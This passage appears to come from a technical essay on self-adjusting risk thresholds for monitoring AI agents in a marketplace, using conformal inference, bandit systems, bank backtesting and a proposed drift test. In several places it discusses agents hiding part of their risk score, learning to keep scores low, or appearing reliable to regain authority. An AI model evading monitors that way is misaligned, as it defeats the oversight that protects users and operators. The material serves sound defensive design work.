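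But if each investigation takes three weeks, another 700 or so harmful interactions go through before the results are in. Halving the investigation time brings the alarm forward by more than ten days without any additional audits, compared with eight days for the tenfold increase in audits.

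## Should a threshold adjust itself?

After an alarm, somebody has to choose a new threshold, and agents keep working under the old one until then. A threshold that updates itself avoids this delay. But it can also drift along with the agents' conduct, because many update rules respond the same way to a change in conduct and a change in measurement. The evidence on self-updating thresholds so far comes from proofs, simulations, and tests on stock prices, single language models and small scripted pipelines.

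### Recalibrating on a schedule or after an alarm

The simplest approach is to recalibrate at fixed intervals. Suppose harmless agents' scores in the two-curve example rise by 0.1 standard deviations a month. With quarterly recalibration, the false alarm rate climbs from 5% to about 9% before each reset. With monthly recalibration, it reaches only 6%, but the operator has a third as many new cases each time, so each new limit is less precise. A sudden change is harder to handle. If a popular model changes the day after a quarterly recalibration, the limit stays wrong for almost three months.

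An operator can instead recalibrate only after a drift alarm, which uses fewer labelled cases while the market is stable. This depends on the alarm working. Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor, with its badly set limit, gave only a mild warning about a substantial drift. An alarm is also most likely when chance has pushed recent scores up, so an operator who recalibrates on the scores that triggered it will tend to set the limit too high. Fresh cases avoid this bias but take time to collect.

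### A limit that follows the harm

An operator without labels might freeze the 5% of agents with the highest scores and recompute the score threshold every month. This rolling percentile works well when a stricter checker adds the same amount to every score, because the threshold rises by that amount too.

The limit moves exactly the same way if scores rise because every agent has become more harmful. In this table, all agents' scores start in a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then rise as the agents' conduct worsens.

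| Rise in every agent's score | Frozen under the fixed limit | Rolling limit | Frozen under the rolling limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.645 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 2.145 | 5% |
| 1 | 26% | 2.645 | 5% |
| 2 | 64% | 3.645 | 5% |

In the last row, an agent that scores 3.5 keeps working, although the original limit would have stopped it at half that score. The operator would see nothing unusual. If scores rise by 0.1 a month and each month's limit comes from the previous month's scores, the rule freezes about 6% of agents every month. After a year, a fixed limit would be freezing 33% a month.

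A rolling percentile acts as a quota, so it also fails when harmful agents become more common. With the usual two curves and 10% of agents harmful, freezing the top 5% catches 46% of the harmful ones. If their share rises to 30%, the same quota catches 17%, and the number missed per thousand agents rises from 54 to 250. Indexing a spending limit to the average payment has the same weakness.

Agents may also influence the data the operator uses for recalibration. The operator's own updates certainly do, and *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) calls this loop feedback covariate shift. Suppose an operator permanently removes the top 5% of agents each month and computes the next limit from those that remain. If no agents join and scores stay the same, the rule removes 40% of the agents in ten months, even if all of them are harmless.

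*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) corrects for such effects by reweighting the calibration data to match the policy now in use. That requires knowing how a new policy changes the data, and a marketplace operator can't know in advance how other people's agents will respond.

### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference adjusts a threshold after each observed error instead of following the scores alone. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for forecasts that give a range of likely outcomes, but the same update can control a false alarm rate:

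αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ).

Here α is the target error rate, say 5%, and t counts the cases the operator has confirmed to be harmless. The operator sets the limit so that a share αₜ of the harmless calibration scores lies above it, where αₜ is the working rate. The value of errₜ is 1 if the rule flagged harmless case t and 0 if it did not. The step size γ controls how far the working rate moves each time.

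With a step of 0.01 and a working rate of 5%, a false alarm lowers the working rate to 4.05%, which raises the limit in the two-curve example from 1.645 to about 1.745. A harmless case that passes raises the working rate to 5.05%, which lowers the limit slightly. Nineteen such cases cancel one false alarm, so the working rate stays level on average when one harmless case in twenty triggers an alarm.

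Gibbs and Candès prove that after T rounds the average error rate differs from the target by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (T × γ),

where α₁ is the starting value. The proof relies on the working rate being unable to wander far. Below zero, the rule flags nobody, so no false alarm can push the rate lower. Above one, it flags everybody, so the rate must fall. Since every error moves the rate by a known amount, a rate that stays within bounds also limits the number of errors.

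With a step of 0.01 and a start and target of 0.05, the bound is 0.96 / (0.01 × T). After 1,000 rounds, the average false alarm rate is within about 0.10 of the target, or between zero and nearly 15%. After 10,000 rounds, it is within about 0.01, or between 4% and 6%. An operator who confirms 50 harmless cases a week would need 20 weeks to reach 1,000 rounds and almost four years to reach 10,000.

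The bound requires no assumptions about how the data change, but it covers only a long-run average. A rule that froze no agents for nineteen weeks and every agent in the twentieth would also average 5%, so the bound guarantees nothing for a particular agent or week. Nor does it guarantee detection, since it would hold even if the risk scores were random numbers.

The method can perform much better in practice than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès tested it on forecasts of stock market volatility, with a 10% target error rate and a step of 0.005. The adaptive forecasts' error rate stayed close to the target over two-year windows, while a fixed rule failed badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 crisis. But the next day's prices show whether a volatility forecast was wrong, and an agent marketplace rarely gets such quick and complete feedback.

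*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) calls the method highly sensitive to its step size and lists several successors that address the problem. In the two-curve example, suppose harmless scores rise by half a standard deviation. Ignoring chance variation, a step of 0.01 removes about nine tenths of the excess false alarms within 100 known harmless cases, while a step of 0.001 takes about 1,000. But the working rate now has to settle near 1.6%, and with the larger step, two false alarms in a row can push it below zero. The rule then flags no case, however dangerous, until about six harmless cases have passed.

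An operator can also recompute the calibration scores from a moving window, as *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) does in many of its experiments. The error feedback comes only from confirmed harmless cases, so the threshold does not simply follow rising harm as a rolling percentile of all agents does. When the two groups' scores start to overlap more, this method holds false alarms at 5% but misses more harmful cases.

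### When the operator cannot see the errors

The update depends on knowing whether each decision was wrong, but the threshold's decisions can keep the operator from discovering many of the errors. If the operator learns the truth only about agents it allowed to continue, it never records a false alarm. Each harmless agent that passes then lowers the limit a little, and with the settings above, the rule flags every agent after 1,900 harmless ones have passed. If the operator instead investigates only flagged agents, every harmless case it confirms is a false alarm, which raises the limit. After six false alarms, the rule flags no agents, and the operator gets no further feedback that could correct it.

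In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested the method on six open language models, using tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. A rule accepted or withheld each output according to a reliability score. When Kotte moved the rule from one dataset to another, it missed its target in 14 of 16 cases, both with a fixed limit and with each of seven step sizes. When conditions changed gradually, adaptation cut violations from 60% to 4%. Kotte attributes the failures to a lack of feedback on withheld outputs.

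These results need checking, because the update rule in the paper appears to have the wrong sign. Outputs are accepted if they score above the threshold, but the rule lowers the threshold after a bad output, which makes it more permissive when it should become stricter. If the experiments used this version, they are weak evidence about adaptive conformal inference. The rule also counts each withheld output as having no error, so even with the sign corrected, it would control failures as a share of all outputs rather than of accepted outputs. With a 10% target and half of the outputs withheld, 20% of the accepted ones could be wrong.

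Random audits can supply the missing feedback. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) consider a system that never learns whether its own decisions were right. In each round, it either decides a case itself or sends it to someone who establishes the truth. The system sends cases at random, and each answer shows how every candidate threshold would have performed on that case, including those not in use. The method then favours the thresholds with the best estimated record.

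Over T rounds, the method needs feedback on roughly 1 / T^(1/3) of the cases, which is 10% over 1,000 rounds, 4.6% over 10,000 and 1% over a million. Skalse and colleagues prove that the shortfall from the target shrinks at the same rate, and that choosing cleverly which cases get feedback cannot improve the worst-case guarantee. Their proof assumes that the whole sequence of cases is fixed in advance, so it covers arbitrary drift from outside causes but not response shift.

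### Choosing among several limits

Skalse and colleagues' method is related to the multi-armed bandit, a standard way to choose repeatedly among options whose results are unknown. A bandit tries several limits, uses the most successful ones more often and occasionally returns to the others in case conditions have changed. Marín and Chaudhary's *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes RiskGate, a system for governing AI agents that uses a bandit to choose among seven or eight limits. The bandit gradually discounts old results, so its choices depend mainly on roughly the last thousand decisions.

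A bandit learns to maximize whatever rewards it is given. In RiskGate, blocking a harmful action earns 1.5 points and missing one loses 1, a difference of 2.5. Allowing a harmless action earns 0.5 and blocking one loses 2, also a difference of 2.5. These rewards therefore train the bandit to treat a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. In the two-curve example with 10% harmful agents, the best limit under these rewards is 2.13, which catches 64% of the harmful agents. The earlier limit of 1.49, chosen for the case where a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, catches 84%. Marín and Chaudhary write that missed fraud costs far more than blocked legitimate transactions, so their rewards don't match their stated priorities.

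The rewards also arrive late. A fraud investigation can take months, but the theory behind the bandit assumes immediate results. Marín and Chaudhary argue that a stable delay would only slow learning, but they concede that their argument doesn't cover delays that grow during a crisis, when many cases need investigating at once.

Their paper also illustrates how adaptation can harm one group without any visible change overall. In a calculation with assumed numbers, a bandit algorithm adjusts the limits for a loan-approval agent while the characteristics of minority applicants shift. Over 500 applications, the agent's rejection rate for that group rises from 12% to 38%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12%.

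### An agent whose tools change

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, adapt a threshold to changes in an agent's tools and information sources. They score the risk of each step in a run, such as retrieving a document, calling a tool or writing the answer, and combine the scores as

1 − (1 − S₁) × (1 − S₂) × … × (1 − Sₙ).

A run of three steps with risks of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1 has a combined risk of about 0.35. The rule accepts a run if its combined risk is below a limit, and otherwise stops it, retries or asks a person. Opoku and Banahene choose the highest limit that would have kept accepted failures in past runs below a target, here 8%. To handle drift, they give more weight to past runs that resemble the current one, and make the rule more cautious if there are only a few such runs.

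In the most realistic test, an automated pipeline without a language model searched public text passages and sometimes used a counting tool. Halfway through, the tasks got harder and retrieval got worse. A rule that examined only the final answer then had a risk of 35.5%, compared with 22.9% for a fixed limit on the whole run and 5.5% for the adaptive method. In most of the other experiments, the fixed limit on the whole run did nearly as well as the adaptive method, so much of the benefit came from examining every step.

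The 5.5% is easy to misread because Opoku and Banahene define risk as the share of all runs that the rule accepted and that failed. A rule that stopped every run would therefore score zero. After the change, the adaptive method stopped 86.4% of runs and accepted 13.6%. By this definition, about 40% of the accepted runs failed. Retrieval failed in 91.4% of the harder tasks, so at most 8.6% of runs could have succeeded. A rule that accepted 13.6% of them could hardly have done better.

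Some rejections are unavoidable. As Kotte notes, if a share μ of all cases fails and no more than a share α of accepted cases may fail, any rule must reject at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all cases. With 24% failures and a 10% target, the minimum is 15.6%, even with a perfect score. An operator should calculate this minimum before looking for a better update rule.

Opoku and Banahene also calculate a drift margin, which estimates how far the true risk could exceed the target. It multiplies the distance between current and past runs by a constant L, then adds an allowance for limited data. This assumes that runs with similar measured features have similar risks, and that risk changes by at most L for each unit of distance. They estimate L from runs before the change, so L could be too small if a new kind of failure appears. Failures that leave the measured features unchanged, such as the data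 leaks in the earlier example of two markets with the same scores, add no distance.

Opoku and Banahene audited the margin and found that its median after the change was 0.675. With that margin added to the 8% target, the guarantee allows a risk of about 75%, which is almost no assurance. The measured risk was only 0.3%, but the rule had stopped 97.7% of runs, so the risk couldn't have exceeded 2.3% however badly the agent performed. They present the margin as a warning sign for weak calibration data, and it is more useful for that than as a guarantee.

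### Limits that only tighten

In Marín and Chaudhary's RiskGate, the Autopilot can tighten its limits, leave them alone or stop the agent, but it can't relax them. If a limit seems too strict, it escalates to a person. Marín and Chaudhary rule out automatic relaxation because an attacker who could induce it could make a dangerous agent appear safe. They also argue that a person can review and reverse a wrongly blocked action, but nobody can undo a data leak or a completed fraud.

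That argument is stronger for single actions than for an agent that could lose months of work and its customers because of a false alarm. It also lacks empirical support, since Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection rates, false alarm rates or comparisons with other systems, and leave these to future work. They prove that the Autopilot always has a permitted action, but this is true simply because stopping is always permitted. They call the tighten-only rule the weakest theoretical link in their framework, because it blocks one known kind of attack but doesn't limit how far an attacker could distort the risk estimates in other ways.

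The main drawback of a limit that can only tighten is that false alarms build up. Suppose harmless agents' scores fall by 0.5 for a month because buyers post unusually easy jobs. A rule that keeps 5% of harmless agents above the limit lowers it from 1.645 to 1.145. When ordinary jobs return, the limit stays at 1.145, and the false alarm rate rises from 5% to 12.6% and stays there.

Chance has a similar effect even in a stable market. If an operator estimates the limit each week from 200 new harmless cases and adopts only estimates lower than the current limit, the false alarm rate typically reaches about 9% within a year, because the rule keeps errors that lower the limit and discards those that would raise it. As harmless agents with somewhat high scores leave, the remaining ones may also look more alike, making ordinary variation seem suspicious.

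RiskGate is less strict than the tighten-only rule suggests, because its bandit can switch to a looser limit without a person's approval. Marín and Chaudhary describe the bandit as a slower way to reduce restrictions that is compatible with the rule, but it reopens the route they wanted to close, even if an attacker needs longer to exploit it.

### Giving authority back

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) proposes a policy that withdraws and restores an AI system's authority. The policy takes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a trusted reference process. If the AI recommends putting 80% of a portfolio into shares, the reference recommends 40%, and the AI has a weight of 0.25, the organisation invests 50%. The policy updates its estimates of hidden market conditions as evidence arrives. It lowers the AI's weight when those estimates are uncertain,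 change quickly or point to large losses, and raises it when the evidence improves.

Dixon compared this policy with five simpler ones in simulated markets, with 100 runs for each of four settings for AI quality. The score rises with useful AI advice and falls with risky delegation and frequent changes. The adaptive policy scored highest in three of the four settings. Its lead was largest when the AI was improving (0.0557 compared with 0.0077 for the runner-up) or consistently good (0.0472 compared with −0.0042), where a rule that can't restore authority would lose most. When the AI was always poor, a simple rule that moved back towards the reference did slightly better (−0.0016 compared with −0.0022).

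The comparison favours the adaptive policy because the score measures the kind of objective that the policy optimises. The results are less clear in a replay of real market data. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the policy raised that evidence's weight from 0.26 to 0.76, as intended, but the portfolio's Sharpe ratio (return relative to risk) fell from 1.54 to −0.08.

The tighten-only rule addresses the danger that an AI system will try to regain authority by appearing reliable, but none of the simulated systems tried this. Blending also can't be used for many marketplace decisions, since an agent can't half-deliver a contract. An operator could still restore authority in stages by letting a previously frozen agent take small jobs first and auditing a large share of them.

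### Penalties instead of a cliff

A graded penalty based on soft labels avoids a single cutoff. The operator could charge each agent its estimated chance of harm multiplied by the cost of that harm. If a harmful job costs $100, an agent with a 23% estimated risk pays $23. An agent that disguises its risk to get from 36% to 34% would keep its whole income under a circuit breaker set at 35%, but would save only $2 under the graded penalty. Agents would no longer profit from clustering just below a limit, although agents at every level of risk would gain a little from a lower score.

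Measurement errors also have less abrupt effects under a graded penalty. In the earlier SWARM example, a stricter checker raised a careful agent's measured risk from 23% to 40% without any change in its work. A breaker at 35% would freeze the agent, while the graded penalty would overcharge it by $17 a job. But if the agent earns only $30 a job, its owner will withdraw it, so a steep penalty can have the same effect as a freeze.

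The estimated probabilities drift too, and they may be wrong from the start. In Kotte's tests, the models' average confidence ranged from 74% to 97% across datasets, but their failure rates ranged from 3% to 80%. On the dataset where the models failed most, a graded penalty based on their own confidence would have been at most $26 for an expected harm of $80.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) uses policies that return a probability instead of a verdict, and lists risk calibration and behavioural drift as open problems. It also assumes that agents don't plan to keep their scores low, but warns that an agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn to do so. Using probabilities changes the consequences of each error, but the operator still has to keep them accurate. Admission and emergency stops also remain yes-or-no decisions.

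### Safeguards for a moving limit

SWARM's adaptive acceptance rule did well in simulation, but the signal did not change partway through. Until there is better evidence, an operator can let a threshold adjust itself within boundaries that do not depend on recent data.

The operator can set a fixed outer limit on how far a threshold adjusts itself. Suppose the rolling percentile in the table above may never rise past 2.145. After scores have risen by 1, it freezes 12.6% of agents instead of 5%, and after a rise of 2 it freezes 44%. The increase in freezes makes the problem visible again. The operator should base the limit on the most harm the marketplace can accept, and review it whenever the scoring method changes.

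The limit can also tighten quickly and loosen slowly. If scores rise by 0.1 a month but the limit can rise by only 0.05, the share of agents frozen reaches about 15% after a year, compared with about 6% for an unrestricted rolling limit. Slow loosening also has the drawback that the limit would take ten months to return to its old level after the month of easy jobs described above, though under a tighten-only rule it would never return.

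A reference set, which is a collection of past jobs with known outcomes, helps show why scores have moved. Agents can't see it or add to it, and the operator regularly runs the current checker on it. Suppose scores in the market rise by 0.8 while scores on the reference jobs rise by 0.5. A change in the checker probably accounts for 0.5 of the rise, so the operator can raise the limit by that much. The other 0.3 comes from new tasks or changed behaviour, and the operator should investigate it before raising the limit further. The set needs new examples from random audits as agents and tasks change.

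The operator can also test each proposed change before adopting it. *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a system that detects when an agent drifts from its intended role, compares user prompts with a set of reference examples. Users mark its alerts as right or wrong, and the software uses these labels to propose a revised set. It then tests both the original and revised sets to catch updates that would make detection worse. But the test contains only 100 artificial prompts, half of them deviations, so a fall in detection from 90% to 84% would mean missing just three more deviations. And since users label only alerts, their feedback can help remove false alarms but can't reveal deviations the system missed.

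Finally, a person should approve any loosening beyond a small preset amount, while automatic tightening can take effect immediately. The approver needs recent audit results from both flagged and unflagged agents, because a rolling limit keeps the alarm count steady even while harm rises. If there are too few audits to tell whether harm has increased, the limit should stay unchanged until more results arrive, and the operator should compensate any harmless agents it freezes in the meantime.

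## What would a robustness test for a drifting environment contain?

An operator choosing between a fixed threshold, regular recalibration and a limit that adjusts itself needs to see how each performs while the signal changes. Machine learning researchers, designers of multi-agent games and bank regulators have each built part of a test for this.

### Testing in time order

Many machine learning evaluations shuffle the data before splitting it into training and test sets. An operator who did this with a year of marketplace records would tune the threshold partly on December's cases, so the test could not show how a threshold set in March performs in December. Researchers who study data streams keep the cases in chronological order. In their test-then-train procedure, a system predicts the outcome of each new case, then updates on the actual outcome.

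*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained models on past data and tested them on later data, using yearbook photos, satellite images, hospital records, news headlines and titles of scientific papers. One version of the test has a single cut-off date. The other repeats the split at every date and tests each model on the next few periods. Both record accuracy in the worst period as well as the average. In the yearbook task, models had to tell male from female students. Those trained on photos from before 1970 were right 98% of the time on other photos from those years, but on later photos they averaged 80%, and 63% in the worst period.

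Yao and colleagues report an average drop of 20% across their tasks, although their figures for standard training with a single cut-off date imply about 15%. None of the alternative training methods they tried was consistently more robust than standard training. Newer results are similar. *Temporal Generalization* (Madaan, Chopra and Cho, 2025) tested methods that combine or extrapolate past versions of a model to predict a good future one, and none consistently beat using the latest version.

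Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, arrange such results in a matrix, with a row for each training cut-off and a column for each test period. They conclude that the model with the best score at training time is often the least robust later. On the yearbook photos, the accuracy of the best networks fell from about 93% to 79% on later years, while that of the simplest one fell from 69% to 62%. The best networks were still far more accurate on average, so a test should record the level of performance as well as the drop. An operator could build the same matrix for thresholds by setting one on each month's data and measuring its error rates in every later month. A year of records would give 66 pairs of setting and test months.

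A drop in accuracy can also mean that the task has become harder. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) distinguishes this from an outdated model by dividing the old model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the new period. If the old model gets 60% right and the new one 62%, retraining would hardly help. If the new one gets 90%, the old model is out of date. The paper's "stability horizon" is how long the ratio stays above a chosen level. On satellite images, it averaged 5.1 years for one training method, but the level was set at 0.6, which allows the old model to lose up to two fifths of the achievable accuracy.

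The same comparison matters for thresholds, because even the best threshold performs worse when harmful agents disguise their scores. A test that attributed all of that decline to the update rule would underrate the rule.

Collecting years of new data is often impractical. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict trajectories, re-divides existing data instead. It scores each scenario on some property and withholds those at one end of the scale for testing. A marketplace operator could withhold the largest payments or the jobs with the most tool calls, then check whether a threshold tuned on the rest still works on them. This tests the threshold on unfamiliar work, but the agents in the withheld data cannot react to it.

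### Unfamiliar partners

Agents also change each other's environment. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) uses this to produce tests with little effort. Agents train in a game and then play it, with the same rules and map, alongside agents they have never met. The paper presents about 85 test scenarios built from 21 games. In some, the agents under test are the majority and have to withstand a few strangers, while in others they are a minority and have to fit in with the strangers' conventions. A third kind fills the game with copies of a single agent, which shows whether that agent relies on others to do part of the work.

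High training scores often did not carry over to the tests. In two of the games, agents trained to maximise the group's reward did about as well in training as selfish ones, but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, and defectors exploited them. An operator who tunes a circuit breaker on one simulated population could likewise find that it fails on another. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) keeps the protocol, including the assumption that agents already know the game.

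*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor for language-model agents, the Concordia contest. Twenty-five teams wrote software around the same small model, Gemma 2, for situations such as haggling over prices or organising a strike. They developed it on public scenarios, and the organisers scored it on hidden ones with different settings and partners. The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so this score is weak evidence of what current agents can do. The more lasting finding is that several participants reported markedly higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests overfitting.

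### A backtest with three zones

Banks have tested their risk thresholds against actual trading results for almost thirty years. Each day, a bank's model estimates a loss that the next day's trading loss should exceed only 1% of the time. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count the exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce two or three.

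The committee rejected a single pass mark because none would reliably separate good models from bad ones. It chose three zones instead. This table, derived from the committee's published probabilities, shows how often a model would fall in each zone.

| Exceptions in 250 days | True rate 1% (accurate) | True rate 2% | True rate 3% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green: 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
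| Yellow: 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red: 10 or more | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

A bank in the green zone faces no consequences. In the yellow zone, it normally has to hold more capital unless it can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic. Originally, supervisors multiplied the model's risk estimate by 3 in the green zone and by 4 in the red. In the current version, the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the multiplier ranges from 1.5 in the green zone to 2 in the red.

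The test is weak even with a year of daily data, because a model with twice the intended rate of exceptions stays in the green zone 44% of the time. An operator who checked a new threshold for a few weeks would learn much less.

Three details of the current rules are worth copying. The rules also test each trading desk separately, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year can no longer use the bank's model, even if the bank's average is good. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing by losing records. Banks also compare the model with both their actual profit or loss and the profit or loss they would have made by keeping the previous day's positions. The second comparison separates errors in the model from the effects of later trading. An operator could likewise measure the effect of response shift by simulating each drift twice, once with agents that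 ignore the threshold and once with agents that react to it, and comparing the results.

### March 2020

The zones assume that one day's exception is independent of the next. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, markets became far more volatile than the models had predicted. Suppose daily volatility triples for a month of 21 trading days and the model doesn't adjust. With normally distributed returns, losses exceed the 99% limit on about 22% of days. That produces four or five exceptions in a month, and they stay in the count for a year.

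Many banks had backtesting exceptions at the same time. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) write in the Federal Reserve note *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* that the resulting multipliers would have amplified an already large spike in capital requirements if regulators had not stepped in. Higher requirements in a crisis can force banks to sell or stop trading, which adds to the volatility. According to the same note, supervisors have to balance penalties for poor models against this effect.

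Regulators relaxed the rule. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks temporarily offset the higher multiplier. American agencies let certain banks keep the multiplier they had at the end of 2019, according to RegReport's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020). The European Central Bank also gave relief, but the trade publication Risk.net argued in *Rewards for failure* that banks with better models benefited least.

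The 1996 framework notes that after a major change in the market, many exceptions can have one cause, and that a supervisor might then simply require the bank to update its model quickly. But it gives no test for recognising such a change, and it says this treatment should be extremely rare. An agent marketplace could face the same choice if an update to a popular model pushed hundreds of honest agents over a limit in one day. The operator should decide beforehand what evidence would justify suspending the rule, and the robustness test should include drift that affects many agents at once.

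### What official guidance asks for

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) has a companion report on AI agents, which recommends several things that a drift test could provide. It says independent evaluators should test agents in dynamic, realistic environments. Companies that deploy agents should look for behaviour that emerges when agents interact, even if every agent has passed its own evaluation. The report also recommends testing across separate deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure, because these can fail together.

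Approval before deployment is not enough, because an agent's memory and surroundings keep changing. The companion report recommends continuous monitoring that runs independently of the agent and does not rely on the agent's reports about itself. It leaves each deployer to set the thresholds for intervention. It also describes multi-agent stability as one of the newest principles in the field, and warns that commercial secrecy can prevent companies from testing their agents against each other.

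Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of environment, and who could run such a test differs between them. Where one organisation governs every agent, it can test the whole system. Where several organisations share an environment and accept common rules, they would have to agree to submit their agents. In an open environment with no central authority, nobody can compel anyone to take part. Reid and colleagues also list multi-agent evaluation among the missing methods on which their recommended controls depend. They warn that some oversight techniques rely on properties of current models that may not last, which is a reason to repeat a test after every major model update.

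### Choosing the drift

None of this guidance specifies which changes to test. A reasonable start is to include all four kinds of drift, because they require different responses. The table uses the two-curve example, in which one agent in ten is harmful and a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. The best threshold before the drift is 1.49.

| Kind of drift | Change in the simulator | Best threshold afterwards |
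|---|---|---|
| Base-rate shift | Harmful agents increase from 10% to 20% | 1.16 |
| Covariate shift | High scores become more common, but the chance of harm at each score stays the same | 1.49 |
| Concept shift | A stricter checker adds 0.5 to every score | 1.99 |
| Response shift | Harmful agents hide 0.5 of their score | 1.29 |

Covariate shift and concept shift can both raise the average score, but the operator should leave the threshold alone under covariate shift and raise it under concept shift. A test that included only concept shift, such as a checker becoming stricter, would favour rules that raise the threshold whenever scores rise.

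The test would also vary the shape of the drift. Sudden drift tests how quickly a rule reacts, while gradual drift, such as 0.005 a round for a hundred rounds, tests whether it detects a change that is tiny in any one round. A rule that handles both can still fail under recurring drift. Suppose easy and hard jobs alternate every 50 rounds, and the operator recalibrates every 50 rounds on the latest data. Each new threshold is then fitted to the jobs that have just ended and applied to the other kind.

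Finally, the designer has to choose how many agents drift at once. If 140 of 200 agents run on one model, an update could reach all 140 in the same round, or ten a round for fourteen rounds. Only the first case resembles March 2020, although the average score ends up the same in both.

Four kinds of drift, three shapes and two degrees of correlation make 24 scenarios. Testing four rules in each scenario with 100 random seeds takes 9,600 runs. Scripted agents can do this with little compute. With language models, 200 agents working for 500 rounds would need at least 100,000 model calls per run, or 960 million in total. It makes sense to run every scenario with scripted agents first, then repeat the few most informative ones with language models.

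Whoever tunes the threshold should see only some of the scenarios. A separate person or team should choose the rest, keep them hidden, and run them once, after the tuner has submitted a final rule. The gap between results on the public and hidden scenarios directly measures overfitting, as in the Concordia contest.

### What to compare and record

The test should compare a fixed baseline threshold with one recalibrated on a schedule, one recalibrated after a drift alarm, and an ideal one that the simulator recalculates from its true settings whenever they change. No operator could use the ideal threshold, but it shows how much of the loss was avoidable. Any other update method can be added if it is tested under the same conditions, with the same audits.

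Six measures cover the main ways a rule can fail:

- **False alarm rate over time**, because an average over the whole run can hide a bad month.
- **Accumulated missed harm**, counted from the start of the drift and including harm to people outside the market, which the agents' own earnings leave out.
- **Detection delay**, in rounds. Rules without an alarm get a blank here, not a zero.
- **Recovery time**, meaning the rounds until the rule's loss returns to within a set margin of the ideal threshold's and stays there.
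- **Welfare lost against the ideal**, which removes the part of the loss that no threshold could have prevented.
- **The worst-treated group**, such as the honest agents on one model or the newcomers.

The test could supplement the last measure by calculating how evenly rewards are distributed across the background population, as Leibo and colleagues do. Their scale runs from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same amount. This could reveal a rule that protects the market by permanently excluding a few honest agents.

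### A test to run

The following is a proposed design with no results. It covers one drift, with scripted agents, and fits in a short program.

| Element | Setting |
|---|---|
| Agents | 140 on model A and 60 on model B; one in ten on each model is harmful |
| Length | 500 rounds, with one job per agent per round |
| Scores | Normal, with mean 0 for harmless agents, mean 2.5 for harmful ones and standard deviation 1 |
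| Correlation | One fifth of the variance is a random amount, redrawn each round, that all agents on the same model share |
| Threshold | 1.49 at the start; a higher score blocks that job but does not freeze the agent |
| Drift | From round 251, the score of every agent on model A rises by d, with no change in conduct |
| Drift sizes | d = 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 |
| Audits | 20 random jobs per round, blocked or not, with results five rounds later |
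| Costs | 1 for blocking a harmless job, 5 for letting a harmful one through |
| Seeds | 100 for each drift size, the same ones for every rule |

The first rule keeps the threshold at 1.49. The second recalibrates after rounds 100, 200, 300 and 400. It tries every threshold from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.05 and chooses the one that would have cost least on the latest 500 audited jobs.

The third rule recalibrates in the same way, but only after an alarm, using the next 500 jobs audited. The alarm uses the CUSUM method, with an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5. It subtracts the expected 0.25 from each round's average score and divides the result by that average's normal standard deviation of 0.35. It keeps one running total to detect rises and another to detect falls. After recalibration, the alarm restarts with the average of the 25 rounds used to recalibrate as its baseline. The fourth rule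 uses the ideal threshold, the single value for both models that minimises the expected cost.

With no drift, recalibration can only worsen a rule's performance, because each new threshold contains some sampling error. The run with d = 0 measures how much worse the recalibrating rules perform as a result.

The program can be checked against a few values calculated in advance. Before the drift, the expected cost with the threshold at 1.49 is 139 units per thousand jobs. After a drift of 1, it is about 247 with the same threshold and 167 with the ideal one, which is then about 2.26. Even the ideal threshold treats the groups differently. It blocks about 10% of harmless jobs by agents on model A and 1% on model B, and it misses about 11% of harmful jobs on model A and 40% on model B.

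A rule passes at a given drift size if it meets two conditions in at least 95 of the 100 seeds:

1. Its total cost from round 251 to the end is no more than 20% above that of the ideal threshold.
2. In the last 100 rounds, it blocks no more than 20% of harmless jobs on either model.

The fixed threshold should pass at a drift of 0.5, where its expected cost is about 14% above the ideal, and fail at 1, where it is 48% above. If either result differs, the program probably has an error. The results for the two recalibrating rules are harder to predict because they depend on the noise in the audits, the timing of the alarm and the cost of waiting for results.

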